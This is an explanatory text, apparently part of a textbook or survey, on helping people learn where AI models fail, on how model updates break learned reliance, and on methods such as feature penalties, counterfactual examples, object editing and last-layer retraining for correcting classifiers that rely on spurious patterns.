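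### Why the lessons failed on exam questions

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) investigates why IntegrAI's lessons didn't help on MMLU. It considers three explanations: the model's errors may not form patterns worth teaching, the automatic methods may fail to find those patterns, or team accuracy may be a poor measure of what people learned.

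#### Coverage and error ratio

To judge whether a group of cases is worth a lesson, Stringham and colleagues use two numbers. Coverage here refers to errors:

coverage = (the model's errors in the group) / (all of the model's errors)

error ratio = (the model's errors in the group) / (its correct answers in the group)

Suppose a model makes 200 errors on 1,000 items, and a group of 120 items contains 60 of them. The group's coverage, or its share of all errors, is 60/200 = 0.30. Its error ratio, or errors divided by correct answers, is 60/60 = 1.0. The model is right half the time in this group and 84 per cent of the time elsewhere. A group with high coverage but a low error ratio, such as "complex problems", includes many errors but gives people little reason to overrule any particular answer. If a group has a high error ratio but low coverage, the lesson is reliable but seldom applies.

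Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three, though they note that a lower threshold may be right for medical diagnosis. They then grouped questions by existing labels, using the subjects in MMLU and the school skills in MathCAMPS, a collection of 4,900 mathematics problems. They found patterns worth teaching in both. For GPT-3.5, all five MMLU mathematics subjects met the threshold, as did two health subjects that accounted for 36.7 per cent of the errors in health. Five MathCAMPS skills also met it, accounting for 37.6 per cent of errors.

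#### Which patterns the automatic methods found

The known groups made it possible to test methods that describe failures automatically. Another language model compared each known pattern with the descriptions a method had produced and scored the best match from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its scores agreed closely with a human judge's.

In the simplest method, GPT-4o received all the questions that the model had answered wrongly and described what they had in common. This method's average scores were 4.47 for MMLU mathematics and 3.50 for health, compared with 2.40 and 2.67 for IntegrAI. For abstract algebra, its description included field extensions and cyclic groups and scored 4, while IntegrAI's was about complex mathematical problem-solving and scored 3. The simple method also scored 4 on multiplication and division with fractions. No method reached 4 for virology, where one of the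 closest descriptions covered only biological or biochemical mechanisms.

Descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important, so they could mislead people. The scores measure only whether a method found the known patterns, so a method that also produced false patterns would score just as high. A tutorial that included those false patterns would teach people to overrule the model when it is right.

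#### Predicting the errors

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether people could use the lessons to anticipate errors. They recruited 20 doctoral students in language processing and their friends, after online workers in a pilot gave many careless answers. For each of 20 MMLU questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again.

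Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants (p = 0.0009), and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11. The study didn't measure team accuracy again. The finding that lessons left it unchanged comes from the 2023 experiment, which had different participants.

The gain is less impressive than it first appears. No control group judged the questions twice without lessons. Also, five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response to these was to recognise that no lesson applied. Scores on these five rose from 0 to 63 per cent, which would add about 16 points to the overall score, so much of the improvement may have come from learning when to answer "uncertain".

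Scores rose for two subjects that the descriptions mentioned, from 13 to 87 per cent for global facts and from 60 to 92 per cent for elementary mathematics. They fell from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios, which the descriptions didn't mention. People had learned that the AI did well on sociology and apparently applied this to moral questions too. Before the lessons they predicted that the AI would fail on 16 of the moral scenario questions, and afterwards on only 3. Contrasting examples at the edge of a region are meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but IntegrAI's lessons didn't include them.

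The poor descriptions can't fully explain why the lessons didn't raise team accuracy, because the same descriptions helped people anticipate errors on some subjects.

### Knowing that the model is wrong does not supply the answer

The traffic light task has only two possible answers, so rejecting one leaves the other. On a question with four options, someone who is sure the model is wrong still has three to choose from, and a blind guess is right a third of the time. This may be one reason the lessons helped with traffic lights and not with exam questions. Another may be that people were as good as the AI at spotting traffic lights.

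A lesson also rarely makes anyone certain. It says that the model is unreliable in a group of cases, and overruling it there helps only if the person is more accurate than the model in that group. If people overrule it on every case in the group, accuracy over all cases changes by

(the group's share of all cases) × (the person's accuracy in the group − the model's accuracy in the group)

The model is right half the time on the group of 120 items. A person who would get 80 per cent of them right by overruling it raises overall accuracy by 0.12 × 0.30, or 3.6 points. A person who would get 53 per cent right, as people did on the exam questions without help, raises it by less than half a point. An experiment with 50 people per group has almost no chance of detecting a gain that small, even if everyone learns the lesson perfectly. Someone who would get 40 per cent right lowers overall accuracy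 by overruling the model, even though they are correct that it is unreliable on these items.

Team accuracy and the ability to predict errors are therefore different outcomes, and a designer should measure both. If people can tell where the model fails but have no better answer, the lesson needs to offer them an alternative, such as a calculator for arithmetic or a second opinion for a medical image. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to guide people who know they shouldn't use the model but can't do the task themselves.

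### When the model changes

What people have learned about a model's errors may no longer be true after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent, but its remaining errors are now on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting those predictions and may make worse decisions than before.

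They tested this with a game in which Mechanical Turk workers judged whether boxes were defective. Players could accept an AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or give up the reward to get a correct answer. The AI failed on boxes with a certain combination of visible features, such as blue squares, so players could learn when to accept its answer. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. If the updated AI failed only on some of the same boxes, such as small blue squares, players did better than with no update. If it began to fail on other boxes, they did worse than with no update, because they had to learn the pattern again.

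Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. When they retrained classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, accuracy improved but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. A developer can raise compatibility by training the new model with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right, and the first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only slightly.

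Language models also lose correct answers when developers update them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 difficult exam questions rose by 2.1 points, a net gain of 63 correct answers. Of the 1,245 answers that had been right, 365 became wrong, so about 428 others must have become right. Compatibility, the share of right answers that stayed right, was 0.71. On simpler school mathematics, the same update made only 2.6 per cent of the correct answers wrong. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found that such losses are more common when the overall gain is small, and reduced them by training an extra component for compatibility.

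These figures count single answers, but a lesson is about a group. On the exam questions, the losses were concentrated among answers in which the old model had little confidence, so some may be nearly random and leave a group's accuracy unchanged. But whole groups can change too. Five MathCAMPS skills passed Stringham and colleagues' threshold for GPT-3.5 and only one did for GPT-4o, so at least four of the five lessons for the older model would not have been worth teaching for the newer one.

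A designer can check whether the lessons still hold for each new version of the model by running it on the same labelled cases and recalculating the coverage and error ratio of every group in the tutorial. People who took the old lessons then need to hear which ones no longer hold, or they would keep overruling answers that have become reliable.

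## Correcting the model after a spurious pattern is found

A developer who can retrain a model may be able to remove the spurious pattern, while people who can't change the model can only learn when to overrule it. The choice of correction method depends largely on what information people can supply. The simplest method needs only a list of features to delete. Others need marks on individual examples, outlines of objects, judgements about altered images, or a set of examples labelled by whether they contain the spurious feature.

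### Deleting words or training examples

Ribeiro and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to repair the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Each worker saw ten messages, with ten important words in each, and marked the words the classifier should stop using. The workers were not experts in machine learning and didn't know that the researchers would test the repaired classifier on web pages about religion.

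The experiment had three rounds. In the first, ten workers each listed words, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each list, leaving out its words. Five new workers then examined each new classifier, which produced 50 more, and the final round produced 250. Repeating the process is useful because a retrained classifier may rely on other unsuitable words, such as the names of frequent posters.

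Accuracy on the web pages was only slightly better than guessing at first, and it rose as workers deleted words. It rose more when submodular pick chose the messages than when the researchers drew them at random. Over three rounds, workers deleted an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random messages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three workers in succession could repair a classifier in just under 11 minutes.

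Workers largely agreed on what to delete. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. This agreement is reassuring for obviously irrelevant words like "Posting", but it would be a poor guide to the puzzling words in Qu and colleagues' Amazon reviews.

Deleting words works because each word is a separate feature. Snow in a photograph is not a separate feature, but a developer can remove the training images that contain it. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) did this in *S²COPE* with images of skin lesions, where coloured calibration patches tended to appear with benign lesions. A model that describes images in words produced phrases such as "orange circular marker", and a program used them to flag training images. Of the flagged images, 95.5 per cent contained a patch, and the program found 83.4 per cent of all images with patches.

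The researchers tested the correction by inserting a patch into malignant images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The patch caused errors 74.9 per cent of the time before they deleted the flagged images and retrained the classifier, and 59.9 per cent of the time afterwards. One possible reason the errors remained common is that about one in six of the images with patches were still in the training data.

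### Penalising the wrong reasons

Marks on individual examples can be more precise than deletion, because a feature may be irrelevant in one example and useful in another. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, record such marks in a table A, where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if feature j should not matter in example i and 0 otherwise. They then train the network to minimise

(the usual loss on the labels) + λ₁ × (the sum of (Aᵢⱼ × gᵢⱼ)² over all examples i and features j) + λ₂ × (the sum of the squared parameters)

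The gradient gᵢⱼ measures how fast the network's log probabilities, added up over all labels, change when feature j of example i changes. The first term rewards right answers, the second discourages reliance on marked features, and the third is a standard way to keep the parameters small. If λ₁ is 1,000, a gradient of 0.03 on a marked pixel adds 0.9 to the loss, while the same gradient on an unmarked pixel adds nothing. The network can still use a marked feature if doing so improves its answers enough. Ross and colleagues chose this soft penalty because people's marks may be imprecise.

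Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by accuracy on validation data. If those data also contain the spurious pattern, this method would favour a network that keeps using the pattern. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. Accuracy changed little when one term was ten times the size of the other, but with a much larger λ₁ the labels had too little influence on training, and the network's predictions were no better than random guesses.

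The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. When the square was not marked in any training image, the network's test accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the same kind of network on ordinary digits. When they marked the square in every training image, accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

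Correcting a model may not require marking every training image. In a set of small coloured images, two rules fitted the labels equally well, and the network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels it used in about 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the data, made it switch to the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

When nobody knows which features to mark, the same penalty can produce several networks to choose from. A program trains one network, marks the features with the largest gradients, trains a second network that is penalized for using them, and repeats. An expert then picks the network that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already reached the ordinary accuracy, but by the last round the networks had started to use the squares again in some cases.

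The penalty has done worse in other tests. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained networks on 10 to 1,000 images of simple shapes and tested them on different shapes that followed the same rule. In nine of 14 comparisons, networks trained with the penalty were less accurate than networks trained on labels alone. Tao and Shokri suggest that the two parts of the loss can pull the parameters in opposite directions. They also point out that a network that learns to avoid wrong reasons doesn't necessarily learn the right ones.

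Their alternative is to highlight the part of the image that should determine the label, such as the tip of a triangle or the beak of a bird. Training alternates between improving the network's answers and making its representation of the whole image more like its representation of the highlighted part. With 50 training images of triangles, this method reached 83.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.3 per cent for labels alone and 59.6 per cent for the penalty. These images contained no planted spurious feature, so the penalty had little to correct. But the method also did best when the researchers added coloured or plain squares that gave away the label.

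### Turning corrections into new examples

A developer can also turn people's marks into training examples, which works with any kind of classifier. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, do this in a loop called CAIPI:

1. The program picks an example, typically one that the classifier is unsure about, and shows a person the classifier's answer and a LIME explanation.
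2. If the answer is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not matter.
3. For each marked part, the program makes one or more copies of the example in which that part is different, and gives them the same label.
4. The program adds the example and its copies to the training set, retrains the classifier and starts again.

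Suppose a classifier correctly labels a hotel review as fake, but partly because it contains "chicago". Once a person marks the word, the program adds copies of the review with "chicago" replaced by another word, still labelled as fake.

Adding too many edited copies can reverse the spurious pattern in the training data. Suppose 80 of 100 fake reviews and 20 of 100 genuine ones contain "chicago". Adding one copy without the word for each of the 80 lowers the share of fakes that contain it from 80 to 44 per cent. Adding five copies of each lowers it to 16 per cent, below the 20 per cent for genuine reviews, so the classifier could learn to associate "chicago" with genuine reviews.

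Teso and Kersting tested the copies on pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey square as the digits. Accuracy was 48 per cent without corrections and 82 per cent with one copy of each training image. With more copies, it exceeded the gradient penalty's 85 per cent. But the corrections came from a program that marked the square in every training image without a mistake.

The classifier must also be able to respond to the corrections. On the coloured images with two equally good rules, corrections had little effect on one linear classifier, which could use both rules at once. A version that favoured using few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

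Explanations can show people whether the classifier is improving. Seventeen students watched a simulated classifier through three training sessions in which it gave the same answers. When the explanations settled on the right pixels, 65 per cent of the students believed that it had learned the right rule. This fell to 35 per cent when there were no explanations, and to 12 per cent when the explanations never settled on the right pixels.

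### How the order of examples affects people's corrections

In a loop such as CAIPI, the program decides which examples people see first, and this order might influence their corrections. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier research in which people who saw a system's correct answers first relied on it too much, while those who saw its errors first underestimated it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues ran two experiments, with 713 people in total, to test whether the order also makes people's corrections worse.

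Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the box was correctly placed in 60 per cent of them. For one group, the AI's accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second. For another it fell by the same amount, and for a third it stayed the same.

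The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. On average, people's boxes covered 76 per cent of the face in the improving and worsening groups and 75 per cent in the constant group. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs where the AI had misplaced its box. On these, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped 19 per cent of the AI's, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups, so they were slightly less likely to accept a bad box.

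In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the AI had been updated in between. Their boxes covered an average of 78 per cent of the face in the second session, regardless of what they had seen in the first. The photographs' difficulty mattered far more than order. In the first experiment, coverage was 88 per cent for easy photographs and 62 per cent for difficult ones.

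Developers therefore have little reason to worry about order in tasks where everyone knows what the right explanation looks like. The risk may be greater with hotel reviews, since people who don't know what a fake review looks like might adopt the classifier's first few explanations. The experiments didn't include retraining a model on the corrections, so they don't measure how much damage the remaining mistakes would do.

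### Adding and removing objects

Another way to correct a model is to create the conflict cases that its training data lack. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, do this by editing objects in photographs. Their method, SPIRE, normally needs an outline of every object, and a person decides which patterns are spurious. One classifier, trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, detected 86.6 per cent of tennis rackets in images with people but 41.2 per cent in images without them. When the researchers hid the people in images that contained both people and rackets, the classifier's answer changed 63 per cent of the time.

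The table shows how SPIRE would change a set of 200 images in which rackets and people usually appear together. The last column shows an older method, which removes either the racket or the person at random from each image and adds the result to the set.

| Image contains | Original images | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
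| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

To get 80 more images with only a racket, SPIRE removes the person from 40 images that contain both and adds a racket to 40 that contain neither. It creates the images with only a person in the same way. Afterwards, half of the images with a person contain a racket, and so do half of those without. After random removal, the figures are 62 per cent and 33 per cent, so the presence of a person still helps the classifier predict a racket.

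The balance also prevents the edits from becoming a new spurious feature. Removing an object leaves a grey box. If the researchers covered only people beside rackets, every grey box would appear with a racket, and the classifier could learn to predict a racket from a grey box. In SPIRE's set, only half of the images with a grey box contain a racket.

Plumb and colleagues then searched about 2,700 pairs of objects in the full collection. For 29 pairs, hiding one object changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40 per cent of the time. Some of these patterns were negative. For example, the presence of a cat made the classifier less likely to report a tie. They corrected all 29 patterns and measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. Average precision rose from 46.2 to 47.3 per cent on images balanced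 like those in the table, and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 per cent on ordinary images.

The gain was much larger for a classifier that relied partly on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets. Average precision rose from 48.9 to 83.2 per cent on balanced images and fell from 95.0 to 92.8 per cent on ordinary ones. Both tests used only unedited photographs, so the classifier could not score well by recognising the edits.

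### Judging generated images

Some spurious features, such as cell size, are not objects that a program can cut out, but an image generator can vary them. People then only need to make yes-or-no judgements. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a generator changes a training image until the classifier's prediction changes. A "teacher" compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the label has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier must have reacted to something else, and the program adds the new image to the training data with its original label.

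For example, a classifier may associate blond hair with women because the training data contain few blond men. To change the classifier's answer for a blond woman, the generator may make the face look like a man's and leave the hair blond. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the image becomes a new conflict case, a blond man labelled "blond". The teacher doesn't need to suspect beforehand that the classifier relies on gender.

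Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on artificial images of a square, where the brightness of the background often matched that of the square. The classifier was supposed to judge only the square. The teachers were:

- a person
- an "oracle", which was a network trained on data without the spurious pattern
- a program that knew which part of the image mattered and checked whether the change was there
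- a program that decided at random

The first three teachers improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. The random teacher reduced its accuracy to chance, which shows that the improvement came from the teachers' judgements and not simply from having more images. However, brightness is easy for a person to judge, and the comparison might turn out differently with medical images. Bender and colleagues also consider human teachers impractical when an experiment needs feedback on thousands of images.

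The method needs a good generator. When the researchers replaced theirs with an older one, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1 per cent instead of rising to 94.5. They decide when to stop based on the share of generated images in which the teacher agrees that the right feature changed, not on accuracy on validation data.

### Retraining only the last layer

A developer who already has enough conflict cases may not need to generate any. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, a 2022 paper, introduced a method called deep feature reweighting. The developer trains a network on all the data in the usual way. Its earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, which typically describe both the object and the background, and its last layer weights these numbers to predict the label. The developer then retrains only the last layer, using a small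 set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

A group here is a combination of a label and the presence or absence of the spurious feature. For example, wolves and huskies, each with and without snow, make four groups. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Test photographs | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves in snow | 450 | 441 (98%) | 414 (92%) |
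| Wolves without snow | 50 | 20 (40%) | 42 (84%) |
| Huskies in snow | 50 | 30 (60%) | 43 (86%) |
| Huskies without snow | 450 | 441 (98%) | 414 (92%) |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 932 (93.2%) | 913 (91.3%) |

Retraining slightly lowered the classifier's overall accuracy. But the original classifier recognised only 40 per cent of wolves without snow, which hardly affected its overall accuracy because such photographs are rare. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which here rose from 40 to 84 per cent. Ravuru and Srivastava saw the same kind of trade-off when they retrained BERT's last layer on toxic comments.

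Most of the effort goes into finding and labelling enough examples for each group. The two ends of a spuriosity ranking are a good place to look for them. But the number of groups doubles with each additional spurious feature, so two labels and three such features make 16 groups, some of which may be almost empty.

Bender and colleagues compared last-layer retraining with their own method on five tasks. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, so each group counts equally.

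| Task | Original | Last layer retrained | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, with a copyright tag as the spurious feature | 51.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Two types of ovarian follicle | 65.9% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

In the first four tasks, the spurious feature was very strongly linked to the label and only 1,000 images were available, so there were few conflict cases to retrain on. The last task, from toxicity testing in rats, was to tell two types of follicle apart. Biologists distinguish them by their layers of cells, but one type is usually larger, and the classifier relied on size.

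The comparison was somewhat uneven. The rival methods received perfect group labels, but Bender and colleagues' method mostly used the oracle as its teacher. Such an oracle requires data without the spurious pattern, and a developer with those data could train the classifier on them directly.

Retraining the last layer also can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore retrains a classifier on features selected from all layers. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

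### New errors caused by a correction

A classifier that can no longer use one spurious pattern may rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) attributes this finding to Li and colleagues, who named it the Whac-a-Mole effect in 2023. Suppose snow predicts the right label 95 per cent of the time in a set of training photographs, a photographer's tag 92 per cent and the shape of the animal 88 per cent. If a developer balances the data for snow but not for the tag, the tag becomes the best predictor. Real data usually contain several spurious patterns, and any set of edits covers only some of them.

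The usual tests can miss this problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, points out that they mainly check whether a model avoids the spurious patterns researchers already know about, not whether it now relies on meaningful features.

A correction may also remove something useful. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients if they had asthma. Asthma puts these patients at greater risk, but those in the data did well because hospitals had given them better care. Deleting asthma from the model would stop it from lowering their predicted risk, but would also prevent it from accounting for the danger asthma adds. A better repair would need data on how these patients fare without the extra care.

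No method can avoid such mistakes by studying the training data alone. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains that two different causal processes can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. Someone has to supply the missing knowledge, whether by deleting a word, marking an image or adding a group label.

### Testing the corrected model

The developer should first measure the corrected model's accuracy on conflict cases that nobody used to find the pattern or retrain the model. These should be real examples where possible, because a model trained on edited images may have learned to recognise the edits. If the model is right on 84 per cent of 50 conflict cases, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a test of this size can confirm a large improvement but not a slight one. Correcting one spurious pattern can make the model rely more on another,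 so the developer should also run the same test for every other suspected pattern and look at a new set of explained examples.

The second test is accuracy on ordinary cases, which often falls a little. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common conflict cases are where people will use the model. In the wolf and husky example, retraining lowered accuracy on typical photographs from 98 to 92 per cent and raised it on conflict cases from 50 to 85 per cent. If s is the share of conflict cases in use, the retrained classifier is more accurate overall when

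35 × s > 6 × (1 − s)

which means when s is above about 15 per cent. In the test set it was 10 per cent, which is why overall accuracy fell. The retrained classifier may still be the better choice below 15 per cent if errors on conflict cases do more harm than other errors.
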